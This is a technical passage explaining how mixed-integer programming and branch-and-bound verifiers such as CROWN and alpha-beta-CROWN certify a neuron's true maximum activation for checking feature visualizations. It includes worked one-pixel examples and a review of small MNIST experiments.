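Maximizing y for a hidden neuron is the same problem as finding that neuron's true maximum, so the preprocessing already produces the upper bounds needed to check feature visualizations. If the solver finishes, it also produces an image that reaches the maximum. But verifiers often compute bounds only for images close to one photograph, and those bounds don't cover the rest of a visualization's input domain.

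A faster variant drops the whole-number requirement, so that each bound takes only a linear program. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* combines the methods. It first tries interval arithmetic and moves on to linear programs only if the ReLU might still be either on or off. Once the sign of z is certain, a better bound would not improve the encoding. (The neuron whose visualization one is checking is an exception, because there the bound itself is the result.)

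Plate and colleagues used only linear programs to tighten bounds. They argue that solving a full mixed-integer program for every bound soon takes more time than it saves in the main problem. This objection is weaker when the goal is to check many hidden neurons, since the bounds are then the main result.

Another method rescales the hidden neurons, which changes the units of their activations but not the network's output. Plate and colleagues solve a convex problem to find scaling factors that make the weights and biases small overall. In a network with ten hidden layers, this reduced the hidden neurons' bounds about as much as linear programming did. With both methods, the bounds no longer clearly grew exponentially with depth. But rescaling alone did not improve the interval bound on the network's output. Comparing the hidden neurons' bounds with a visualization also requires converting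 them back to the original units.

### Stopping a solve early

A solver may need hours to find a neuron's exact maximum, but stopping it at any time still gives a valid upper bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* makes this point against an earlier paper that claimed otherwise. The solver divides the problem into cases and computes an upper bound for each from its relaxation. Because every image in the domain belongs to some case, the true maximum can't exceed the highest bound among the open cases, or the best activation found so far if that is higher. This overall bound falls as the solver works through the cases.

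The value of u should be the solver's upper bound, even if the solver has found no image that reaches it. For example, if the solver stops with an image that reaches 7.1 and an upper bound of 9.4, u is 9.4. Using 7.1 would exclude any image that takes the neuron above 7.1, and the bounds for all later layers could be wrong. With 9.4, the later bounds may be looser than necessary, but they remain valid.

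### How much tightening helps

Fischetti and Jo measured the effect on five small classifiers of handwritten digits. The task was to find the smallest total change to an image that makes the network choose a particular wrong digit, with a score at least 20 per cent above every other. Each pixel could take any value from 0 to 1, as in feature visualization, though the objective differs from maximizing a neuron. They ran 100 cases per network on a notebook computer, with a limit of 300 seconds per case. They had computed the tightened bounds beforehand, spending at most five minutes on each.

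In the bachelor's thesis *Retraining deep neural networks using mixed integer linear optimization*, Koot (2021) repeated the experiment with newly trained networks of the same sizes and also reported how long the preprocessing took. Koot computed the bounds once exactly and once with a limit of one second per bound.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Fischetti and Jo: solved without → with tightening | Koot: solved without tightening → with 1-second bounds → with exact bounds | Koot: preprocessing with 1-second limit | Koot: preprocessing with exact bounds |
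|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-8-8 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 30 s | 30 s |
| 8-8-8-8-8-8 | 97% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 106 s | 169 s |
| 20-10-8-8 | 64% → 100% | 97% → 100% → 100% | 91 s | 765 s |
| 20-10-8-8-8 | 24% → 98% | 69% → 100% → 100% | 92 s | 1,845 s |
| 20-20-10-10-10 | 7% → 67% | 0% → 29% → 45% | 154 s | 10,096 s |

On Fischetti and Jo's largest network, tightening raised the share of solved cases from 7 to 67 per cent and cut the average gap between the solver's upper and lower bounds from 72 to 11 per cent. It also made the solver more than ten times faster at maximizing hidden neurons in the 8-8-8 network.

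Koot's results suggest that rough bounds are often good enough. On the 20-10-8-8-8 network, the one-second limit cut preprocessing from about half an hour to a minute and a half, and the solver still finished every case. The exact bounds led to more solved cases only on the largest network, where they took almost three hours to compute. That network has 70 hidden and 10 output neurons, each with two bounds, so an exact bound took about a minute on average. Someone checking visualizations would also get the maximum of every hidden neuron from that computation.

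The way a verifier uses the bounds also affects its speed. Some early verifiers replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. They therefore treated a ReLU with a range from −10 to 1 as if it ranged from −10 to 10. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports that making this change in its own verifier raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. Almost all of the extra time went into computing the bounds.

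Plate and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They trained 1,080 networks with up to ten hidden layers to imitate three mathematical functions, and then minimized each network's output. Linear programming roughly halved the distance between l and u compared with interval arithmetic. On problems that the solver finished with both methods, linear programming cut the solving time to 57 per cent on average, but it hardly increased the number solved within 300 seconds. These networks had only two inputs, so the results may not carry over to images.

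### Stronger formulations

Even with exact l and u, the big-M relaxation can be loose, because it treats a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has two inputs between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0. But z is −0.5 there, and the bounds are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the relaxation allows y = 0.25 with δ = 0.5. The following constraint removes this false solution:

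y ≤ x₂ − 0.5δ

The constraint excludes no true solution. When the neuron is off, y is 0 and x₂ is at least 0. When it is on, y equals x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which is at most x₂ − 0.5 because x₁ is at most 1. When x₂ is 0, the constraint allows only y = 0.

The error can be much larger with more inputs. For example, if a neuron adds up 784 pixels between −1 and 1, its true output for an image with equal numbers of black and white pixels is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows values up to 392.

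Anderson and colleagues derive a constraint of this kind for every subset I of a neuron's inputs. If the weights are positive and input i ranges from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, the constraint is

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ wᵢUᵢ)δ,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest. For a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ swap places. Taking all inputs or none gives back the two upper constraints of the big-M formulation. The full set of constraints gives the tightest possible relaxation for a single neuron whose inputs can vary independently within their ranges.

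A neuron connected to 784 pixels has 2^784 such subsets, far too many to write down, but the solver needs only a few. It starts with the big-M formulation and solves the relaxation. For each input, it compares wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ)) with wᵢUᵢδ at the current solution, and puts the input into I if the first is smaller. If the current solution violates any of the constraints, this I gives the one it violates most. The solver adds that constraint, called a cut, and solves the relaxation again. Finding a cut takes work proportional to the number of inputs.

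On their smaller network, Anderson and colleagues tested whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could alter the label. The solver took 174 seconds on average with the new cuts. With the big-M formulation and its standard cuts, it averaged 1,233 seconds and failed to finish 79 of the 100 instances within half an hour. On a larger network, they compared only the upper bounds computed before the solver split the problem into subproblems. The new cuts lowered the bound by 15 per cent in 8 seconds, while the standard cuts lowered it by 18 per cent in 613 seconds. The bound was still about 255, and proving that the label could not change would have required a bound below zero.

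Giving each neuron its own copy of all its inputs produces an equally tight relaxation but makes the program much bigger. For the larger network, the solver could not finish even the linear relaxation of that version in half an hour. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that divides a neuron's inputs into groups and adds variables for each group. One group gives a relaxation as strong as big-M's, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation. Intermediate numbers of groups can work better than either.

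All these formulations treat neurons one at a time, which limits how tight they can be for a whole network. Other constraints link neurons in different layers. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo, 2024) describes a simple one for neurons after the first hidden layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a neuron with a zero or negative bias can be on only if at least one of the neurons that feed it through positive weights is on. The constraint therefore limits the neuron's δ to at most the sum of those neurons' δ's.

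*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses the search to derive constraints that link neurons' on/off states. Suppose the solver has proved that no image with neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off can beat the best image found. The constraint δ₃ ≤ δ₈ then rules out this combination in every remaining case. The paper also proves that a constraint involving only some of the neurons in such a combination is at least as strong as one involving all of them, so it is useful to find the smallest combination that the solver can exclude.

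Other recent work changes the network so that the mixed-integer program is easier to solve. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) changes it during training, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* removes connections. These methods suit engineers who train a network in order to optimize over it. They are less useful for checking a visualization of an existing network, because a bound proved for the altered network may not hold for the original. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) lists several transformations that avoid this problem by leaving the network's function unchanged while reducing the big-M constants and the number of binary variables.

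## How branch and bound proves a maximum

Branch and bound is the case-by-case search that mixed-integer solvers and most complete verifiers use to lower an upper bound until it meets the best activation found. A target neuron that depends on a single pixel x, between 0 and 1, is enough to show every step:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − 4x)

h₂ = ReLU(4x − 2)

h₃ = ReLU(4x − 3)

a = h₁ + 2h₂ − 4h₃

The activation a falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.25 and stays there until x = 0.5. It then rises to 2 at x = 0.75 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Gradient ascent from x = 0.1 moves to x = 0 and ends with an activation of 1. It doesn't move from x = 0.4, where the gradient is zero, so the activation stays at 0. It moves from x = 0.6 to x = 0.75, where the activation is 2.

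Starts above 0.5 find the maximum, and those below 0.5 miss it. The probability that n random starts all miss is 0.5ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent for five starts and 0.2 per cent for nine. For a real neuron, nobody knows in advance what share of starts leads to the maximum. If the share were one in a thousand, nine random starts would all miss the maximum 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose the finished visualization is the one at x = 0, with a reached activation of 1.

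### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest bound and costs little more than running the network. The pre-activations of the three ReLUs range from −3 to 1, from −2 to 2 and from −3 to 1, so all three ReLUs are unstable. The highest possible h₁ is 1, the highest h₂ is 2 and the lowest h₃ is 0, which gives

a ≤ 1 + 2 × 2 − 4 × 0 = 5.

As with the earlier one-pixel function, reaching this bound would require the pixel to be black and white at once.

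### Linear bound propagation

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, a method that keeps track of such conflicts, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN bounds each ReLU's output by two lines instead of two numbers. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z between l and u, the upper line is the upper edge of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

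CROWN then works backward from the target neuron:

1. Write the activation as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its own weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only pixels remain. The result is linear in the pixels, so its maximum follows from the signs of the coefficients, as for a first-layer neuron.

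In the example, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ 1 − x and h₂ ≤ 2x, and the lower line is h₃ ≥ α(4x − 3). Substituting them gives

a ≤ 1 + 12α + (3 − 16α)x.

With α = 0 this is 1 + 3x, which is at most 4. The bound is lower than 5 because the limit on h₁ now falls as x rises. With α = 1 it is 13 − 13x, which is 13 at x = 0, a valid bound but worse than the one from interval arithmetic.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required both lines to have the same slope, which here means α = 0.25 and a bound of 4. CROWN can set the slopes separately for each neuron. Zhang and colleagues used it to compute bounds for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also covers smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

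In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tighten the bound by using its gradient to adjust each α, a method known as α-CROWN. In the example, the bound is 4 − 4α for α up to 3/16 and 1 + 12α beyond that, so the best choice is α = 3/16, which gives a bound of 3.25. This is also gradient search, but it adjusts the proof instead of the image. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search gets stuck, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid.

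### The triangle relaxation

A linear program can use the whole triangle for every unstable ReLU. For h₃ it applies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z together, while CROWN has to settle on one line. The relaxed problem is then to maximize

1 + 3x − 4 max(0, 4x − 3),

which peaks at x = 0.75 with a value of 3.25.

This equals the best CROWN bound because, when the ranges l and u of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best values of α always give the same bound as the linear program. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear program because the ranges of later neurons depend on the α's of earlier ones, so adjusting the α's can shrink the triangles. A linear program must keep the triangles fixed, since treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Xu and colleagues show a case in which α-CROWN soon gives a tighter bound than the original linear program. A new linear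 program built with the improved ranges then gives a slightly tighter bound still.

The triangle bound leaves a certified gap of 2.25 for the visualization at 1, of which 1 is shortfall and 1.25 is slack. The solver has to split the problem to remove the slack.

### Splitting the problem

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that several verifiers with different origins are versions of one algorithm. They write it for finding a minimum. For a maximum it runs as follows:

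1. Compute an upper bound for the whole input domain, and record the best activation known, for example that of the visualization.
2. Pick an open case and an unstable ReLU in it. Split the case in two, one with the ReLU on (z ≥ 0) and one with it off (z ≤ 0).
3. Recompute the neurons' ranges and the upper bound in each new case. Run the network on any promising input, such as the one that maximizes the relaxation, and keep it if it beats the best activation known.
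4. Discard every case whose upper bound is no higher than the best activation known, and every case that no input satisfies.
5. Stop when no case is open, or when the highest remaining bound is within a chosen tolerance of the best activation known.

In the example, let the solver split on h₂.

If h₂ is off, then 4x − 2 ≤ 0, so x lies between 0 and 0.5. The pre-activation of h₃ then lies between −3 and −1, so h₃ is off too. The pre-activation of h₁ lies between −1 and 1, which gives a new upper line, h₁ ≤ 1 − 2x. The activation is therefore at most 1, at x = 0. The visualization already reaches 1, so the solver discards this case.

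If h₂ is on, x lies between 0.5 and 1, and h₂ equals 4x − 2 exactly. The pre-activation of h₁ lies between −3 and −1, so h₁ is off. Only h₃ is still unstable, and the relaxed problem is to maximize

8x − 4 − 4 max(0, 4x − 3).

The maximum is 2, at x = 0.75. Running the neuron on x = 0.75 also gives 2, so the bound is exact and the solver doesn't need to split on h₃. No open case remains, so 2 is the true maximum.

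| Method | Upper bound | Certified gap for the visualization at 1 | Bound slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN with α = 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Best α, or triangle relaxation | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| After the split on h₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The shortfall is 1 in every row. The split lowers the certified gap from 2.25 to 1 without changing the visualization, and the remaining gap is due entirely to the search that produced the visualization.

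Recomputing the ranges after a split can tighten the bound. With the old range for h₁, the solver would still allow h₁ to be as large as 1 − x when h₂ is on, and the bound for that case would be 2.25 instead of 2. But updating every range after every split is slow in a large network. Bunel and colleagues found that updating only some of the layers is sometimes enough.

### Which ReLU to split, and which case to take next

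A split on h₃ would also have finished the proof, with a bound of 2 in both cases. After a split on h₁, the solver would need a second split, because with h₁ off, x can be anything from 0.25 to 1 and the triangle bound is still 2.67.

With thousands of unstable ReLUs, repeatedly choosing poor ones to split can make the search impractically long. Bunel and colleagues use a quick-to-compute formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, and choose the ReLU with the highest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, uses such estimates to shortlist candidates, then computes actual bounds for them.

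A solver can also split the range of a pixel. In the example, cutting the range of x at 0.5 gives the same two cases as splitting on h₂. Splitting input ranges works well for networks with few inputs, but halving the range of one pixel among hundreds usually changes the bound very little. Bunel and colleagues therefore recommend splitting on ReLUs for convolutional networks with many inputs.

The order in which the solver examines cases matters most when it is looking for an input that breaks a property. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each case a score that rises with the number of splits already made and with how far its bound is from proving the property. High-scoring cases are more likely to contain a counterexample. Their verifier favours these cases but sometimes tries others, and was up to 24.7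 times faster than existing tools on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* uses a similar score and reports the clearest gains on problems where a counterexample exists.

A counterexample to a visualization is an image with a higher activation. If the visualization is poor, examining cases in a good order can reveal a counterexample early. The order helps less with proving a maximum, because the solver must still deal with every case whose bound is above the true maximum.

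### How the visualization speeds up the proof

When the solver discards a case, it skips all the splits below it. It decides which cases to discard by comparing their bounds with the best activation found so far, and gradient ascent supplies a first value with little computation. In the example, the visualization had an activation of 1, so the solver could discard the case with h₂ off as soon as it had the bound. If the solver had started from the failed search at x = 0.4, where the activation was 0, that case would have stayed open until the solver found an input with an activation of 1.

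A better starting image lets the solver discard more branches. *E-Globe* therefore replaces the usual gradient search, which often stops far from the optimum, with a nonlinear program. It splits each pre-activation into a positive part p and a negative part q, as Fischetti and Jo do, but requires p × q = 0 instead of adding a binary variable. Any solution then corresponds to a forward pass of the network, so its value is a real activation. The solver for this program can also stop at a local maximum, but in the paper's experiments it found better solutions than gradient search. The verifier also uses the solution's pattern of active and inactive ReLUs to help choose which ReLU to split next. After each split, the nonlinear solver starts from its previous solution, since only a few constraints have changed.

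A good image can't lower the bound of any case, so the solver would have had to examine the case with h₂ on even if the visualization had already reached 2. A solver that always splits the case with the highest bound never splits one whose bound is below the true maximum, even if it starts without an image. The visualization saves more work when the solver uses a different order or splits many cases at once. A poor visualization can slow the proof down, but the proof will still be correct.

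### From a yes-or-no verifier to a maximum

To check whether the activation can exceed t, one adds a final layer that computes t − a(x) and uses the verifier to try to prove that the layer's output is never negative. Strong and colleagues describe two ways to find the maximum from such yes-or-no answers.

Bisection works with an unmodified verifier. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the maximum and sets t halfway between them. If the verifier finds a counterexample, its activation becomes the new lower limit, and if the verifier proves the bound, t becomes the new upper limit.

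In the example, the visualization gives a lower limit of 1 and the triangle relaxation an upper limit of 3.25:

1. For t = 2.125, the verifier proves that no input exceeds t. The limits are now 1 and 2.125.
2. For t = 1.5625, it returns an input, perhaps x = 0.7, where the activation is 1.6. The limits are now 1.6 and 2.125.
3. For t = 1.8625, it might return x = 0.74, with an activation of 1.92. The limits are now 1.92 and 2.125.

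Each answer at least halves the distance between the limits, so at most 15 queries bring it from 2.25 to below 0.0001, the tolerance that Strong and colleagues used. But each query is a separate branch-and-bound search, and many queries repeat the same splits. The proofs also get harder as t falls toward the maximum, because the verifier has to remove more slack. If a query runs out of time, the upper limit does not change.

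Strong and colleagues' other method turns the verifier's search into an optimizer. An ordinary verifier stops at the first input that breaks the property, but the modified search records that input's activation as the best so far and continues. For each case, the search either shows that the case can't beat the best known activation, solves it exactly, or splits it further.

MarabouOpt adds branch and bound to Marabou, an existing verifier. For each case, it maximizes the activation with a linear program. If the program's optimum is below the best activation known, MarabouOpt discards the case. Otherwise it runs the network on the input from the program's solution. If the network's activation equals the program's optimum, the case is solved. If the activation is lower, the relaxation has overestimated it, and MarabouOpt splits the case in two by fixing another ReLU as on or off. Once it has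 fixed every ReLU in a case, the linear program is exact, so the search must end.

In a small example search tree from Strong and colleagues, the solver makes two splits and then finds an input that reaches 9. It then discards one case because its upper bound is only 7 and another because no input satisfies it.

MarabouOpt's linear program is looser than the triangle relaxation. It keeps y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and a fixed upper limit on y, but leaves out the sloped edge. In the one-pixel example, its first bound would be 5, no better than interval arithmetic. Even so, the integrated search solved more problems than bisection on three of the four sets of test problems. But bisection works with any verifier, without changes to its code. If the verifier can't settle every question, the lowest t it proved is still an upper bound.

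Strong and colleagues also discuss tools that compute every output the network can produce, as a collection of flat-sided sets. Finding the maximum then takes one linear program per set, but the number of sets can grow exponentially. Some of these tools don't record which inputs lead to which outputs, so they would give a neuron's true maximum without an image that reaches it to compare with the feature visualization.

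### Searching on a GPU

Linear programs are hard to run in parallel on a GPU. CROWN's backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound many cases at once. Xu and colleagues split 200 to 400 cases at a time. The current version of their verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

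Plain bound propagation doesn't use all the information in a split. When h₂ is on, it replaces h₂ with 4x − 2 but still lets x range from 0 to 1, so it doesn't deduce that h₁ must be off.

The same weakness can prevent the search from ever finishing. Suppose the solver sets h₃ on, which requires x ≥ 0.75, and both h₂ and h₁ off, which requires x to be between 0.25 and 0.5. No pixel value satisfies all three. But bound propagation still computes −4(4x − 3) = 12 − 16x and gives an upper bound of 12, at x = 0. No ReLU is left to split, so the solver cannot lower this bound. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete for this reason. To fix this, they called a linear programming solver when the search got stuck or had accumulated 12,000 open cases.

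Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to do without that solver. They add to the bound a multiple β of each split's constraint, where β is zero or positive. When h₂ is on, 4x − 2 is never negative, so

1 − 4x ≤ 1 − 4x + β(4x − 2).

The left side is the pre-activation of h₁. With β = 0, the right side can be as high as 1 for x between 0 and 1. With β = 1, it is −1 for every x, which proves that h₁ is off.

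Multipliers can also rule out the contradictory case, where h₂ is off and h₃ is on. In this case, 2 − 4x ≥ 0 and 4x − 3 ≥ 0. Adding β times each expression to 12 − 16x gives 12 − 16x − β, which is at most 12 − β. As β grows, this bound falls below any number, so the case contains no input and the solver can discard it.

The verifier adjusts the α's and β's together by gradient steps, and every allowed setting gives a valid bound. If the ranges for the hidden neurons are held fixed, the best settings give the same bound as the linear program with the splits included. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these bounds is complete.

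They tested the method on 100 robustness problems for each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a limit of one hour per problem. On the first classifier, an earlier verifier based on linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average for about 1,000 splits and ran out of time on 36 per cent of the problems. The new method took 118 seconds for about 208,000 splits and ran out of time on 3 per cent. However, the problems allowed only small changes to a given photograph, which leaves far fewer ReLUs unstable than a visualization's input domain usually does.

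A second experiment measured how much the search adds to bound propagation, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a fully connected network labelled 5 × 100. CROWN alone proved that small changes could not alter the label for 16 per cent of the images, taking less than a second each. Adding branch and bound raised the figure to 69.9 per cent, at 102 seconds per image. Because attacks had already succeeded on some images, the figure could not exceed 84.2 per cent, which left about 14 per cent undecided. For networks this small, the verifier first used most of its allotted time to run a mixed-integer solver, which tightened the ranges of some hidden neurons much as Fischetti and Jo had done.

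The current α,β-CROWN, which took first place in VNN-COMP 2026, combines all of these methods. Its developers' description appears in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The verifier first optimizes the ranges of the hidden neurons and the final bound together. It then splits cases, adds multipliers for the splits, and tightens the bounds further with cuts, some inferred from cases it has already excluded. For smaller networks, it can instead pass the optimized ranges to a mixed-integer solver.

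Li and colleagues describe three commands for using it, one to compute bounds, one to check a property and one to minimize an objective. To check a visualization, the user enters the pixel limits, minimizes −a(x) and reverses the sign of the result. The minimization command returns the best input found and its value. The user also needs the certified bound, which indicates how far that input may be from optimal, as Li and colleagues note.

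*GEAR* (2026) applies the same approach to general optimization problems with continuous variables. It uses the linear bounds and multipliers both to discard regions and to choose where to start searching for better inputs. One GPU step can process thousands of regions.

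## What exact maximization showed on small networks

Fischetti and Jo appear to have been the first to use an exact solver for feature visualization. They described the experiment in only a few paragraphs, first in their 2017 preprint and again in the journal version, *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization* (2018). Strong and colleagues later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried global optimizers for this purpose.

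### The original experiment

Fischetti and Jo trained a small classifier on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. It had three hidden layers of eight ReLUs each and one output for each digit, and it labelled 93.04 per cent of the test images correctly. Pixels could take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each neuron, the solver found an image with the highest possible activation and proved it optimal within a second. They printed some of these images and could see no pattern in them, but limited that observation to their own network.

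Fischetti and Jo also tried a preliminary gradient method, which often found no image with an activation above zero. If the neuron's true maximum is positive, such a search falls short by 100 per cent. The problem may have been easy to fix. Their solver maximized the activation after the ReLU. A gradient search that does the same never moves if it starts from an image where the target neuron is firmly off, like the search that started at x = 0.4 in the one-pixel branch-and-bound example. Erhan and colleagues avoided this by maximizing the pre-activation, which usually has a slope even when the neuron is off. Fischetti and Jo don't say whether their gradient method used the activation or the pre-activation.

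They also left out the step size, the number of steps and starts, and how often the search failed. They didn't publish the solver's maxima or the gradient method's activations, so readers can't calculate how far the gradient method fell short. They did not test a regularized visualization.

The journal version repeats the passage on feature visualization almost word for word. Fischetti and Jo add that they had not investigated the preprint's idea of finding a first image by gradient search and improving it with the solver. They also report how long it took to compute exact bounds for their larger networks, 4,913 seconds in total for the largest. This computation maximizes every hidden neuron, so they had exact maxima for those networks too, but they show no images from them.

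### Two student replications

In 2021, two bachelor's students at Erasmus University Rotterdam repeated the experiment on newly trained networks. One of them, Koot, expected that a hidden neuron might respond to part of a digit, such as a horizontal line in one area of the image. Koot visualized several neurons, found no such patterns, and concluded that the images did not help explain the network. Koot's thesis shows two of the images, one for a neuron in the third layer of an 8-8-8 network and one for a neuron in the third layer of a 20-10-8-8-8 network.

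Zhu (2021), in *Incorporating nonlinear distance metrics in mixed integer linear programming formulations*, trained an 8-8-8 network with 93.19 per cent accuracy, solved the maximization for every neuron in less than a second and saw no pattern either. The thesis prints two images which, by its notation, belong to the second neuron of the second layer and the third neuron of the first layer. The best image for a first-layer neuron shows only the signs of its weights, so the second image is a map of 784 signs, and it already looks like noise.

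These replications make it unlikely that Fischetti and Jo had trained an unusual network. But the replications are not very independent, since the students shared a supervisor and copied the original network sizes, dataset and training method. Each author also judged the images by eye, and neither student compared them with gradient search results.

### Output neurons look more like digits

For the Aalto University bachelor's thesis *Reformulating deep neural networks as mathematical programming problems* (2023), Linkola maximized the ten output neurons of a digit classifier with hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLUs. The network was 93.31 per cent accurate, about the same as the 8-8-8 networks. The resulting images were noisy, but Linkola found that many "clearly resemble" the digit in question. The solver took 1.32 seconds on average, according to the thesis slides, *Reformulating neural networks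 as mathematical programming problems* (2023).

So an image can be optimal and still show a recognizable shape. However, Linkola's experiment differs from the earlier ones in several ways at once. The first layer is four times as wide, training uses Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent, and the targets are output neurons. Unlike a hidden neuron, an output neuron has an assigned meaning, because training directly raises the output for "3" on images of threes.

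Linkola also knew which digit to look for. A stricter test would shuffle the ten images and ask people to match them to the ten digits, where guessing gets one right on average. Linkola also set the bounds on every neuron to −1,000 and 1,000 without calculating them, so the solver would have missed any better image that took a neuron outside that range.

Zhu's thesis may include images for the output neurons of an 8-8-8 network, which would be a useful comparison. Zhu writes that the appendix has images for each label, but captions them as images for hidden units. Zhu does not say whether they look like digits.

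### Why almost every pixel is black or white

None of these works explains the missing pattern, but part of the explanation follows from the mathematics. Take a neuron in the third layer of an 8-8-8 network, which has 16 ReLUs before it, and choose on or off for each of them. Finding the best image for a fixed pattern is a linear program, as Tong and colleagues point out. Here it has two kinds of constraint:

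- each of the 784 pixels lies between 0 and 1;
- each of the 16 ReLUs stays on its chosen side of zero.

Because the pixels are bounded, this linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the region that the constraints define. *Deep Neural Networks and Optimization* (Schönfeld, 2020), another bachelor's thesis, illustrates this with the two-variable problem of dividing a garden between tomatoes and cucumbers, where two constraints meet at a corner. With 784 pixels, at least 784 constraints must hold with equality at a corner. At most 16 of them can come from the ReLUs, so at least 768 are pixel limits.

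At least 768 pixels are therefore fully black or fully white, and at most 16 are grey. This is true for every on-off pattern that an image can produce, including the one containing the true maximum. In the one-pixel example, the best pixel value was a grey, x = 0.75, exactly where h₃ switches on.

The limit on grey pixels can be lowered from 16 to 8. Pixels affect the later layers only through the eight first-layer neurons, so all 16 ReLU constraints are conditions on the same eight weighted sums, and at most eight of them can be independent. By the same reasoning, a fully connected ReLU network always has an optimal image with no more grey pixels than there are neurons in its first layer. The limit is therefore 20 for Koot's larger network and 32 for Linkola's. If several images tie for the maximum, some may contain more grey pixels, but solvers usually return a corner solution, which stays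 within the limit.

### From black and white to noise

Handwritten digits are also mostly black and white, so extreme pixel values alone don't make an image look like noise. It also matters how the solver chooses between black and white. The theory of linear programming provides a rule for this. For each optimal image of the 8-8-8 network there are eight numbers μ₁, …, μ₈, the same for all pixels, that give pixel p the score

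r_p = μ₁w₁ₚ + μ₂w₂ₚ + … + μ₈w₈ₚ,

where w₁ₚ is the weight from pixel p to the first neuron of the first layer, and so on. The pixel is white if r_p is positive and black if it is negative. It can be grey only if r_p is exactly zero.

The image thus shows the sign of each score but not its size. For a first-layer neuron, the score is simply the weight. Suppose half of the 784 weights are 1 or −1 and the other half are 0.01 or −0.01. Giving every pixel with a small weight the wrong colour would lower the activation by less than 4, compared with 392 for the pixels with large weights. Yet the pixels with small weights fill half the image and are just as black or white as the rest. If the small weights have random signs, these pixels can hide a clear pattern in the large weights.

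If the image's norm is fixed, as in Erhan and colleagues' version of the problem, the best image would be a scaled copy of the weights, and the pixels with small weights would be a hundred times fainter than the others. The provably optimal image for the same neuron could therefore look clear under a limit on the norm and look like noise under limits on each pixel.

Linkola saw a similar contrast when using two measures of size to search for the smallest change to a digit that would make the network mislabel it. Minimizing the sum of the absolute changes altered only a few pixels, most of them from black to white or the reverse, while minimizing the sum of squares altered almost every pixel slightly.

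Limiting the number of non-black pixels is another way to remove irrelevant ones. Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) maximized the output neurons of small digit classifiers under such a limit in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*. They gave each pixel a binary variable that must be 1 if the pixel is not black, and capped the sum of these variables. The optimal image therefore has its few non-black pixels where they raise the score most. Images for "0" and "1" were easier to recognize with 20 pixels than with 10.

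The pixels chosen this way carry information about the digits. Zhao and colleagues trained new networks on only 50 selected pixels, and these labelled 80.5 per cent of the test digits correctly, compared with 95.7 per cent for a network of the same size that received all 784. When they also required the solver to select pixels evenly from the four quarters of the image, accuracy rose to 86.6 per cent.

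Gradient ascent without regularization also produces noisy images, partly because extreme pixel values can cause high activations, as *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) notes. The noise in Fischetti and Jo's images is therefore not a reason to distrust exact solvers. Their images are optimal and unregularized, unlike modern visualizations, and the lack of regularization may affect their appearance more than the optimality does.

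An exact solver could also maximize the activation minus a total variation penalty. The corner argument would then apply to patches of equal neighbouring pixels. For the 8-8-8 network, some optimal image would consist of black and white areas with at most eight grey patches, each of a single shade. Nobody appears to have tried this, so we don't know whether the areas would form a recognizable shape.

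### Pixels that are always black

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, and Zhao and colleagues note that many pixels never change across the training images, or change in only a few. The weights from these pixels may still be close to their random initial values, which would be another source of noise, but this is only a hypothesis so far.

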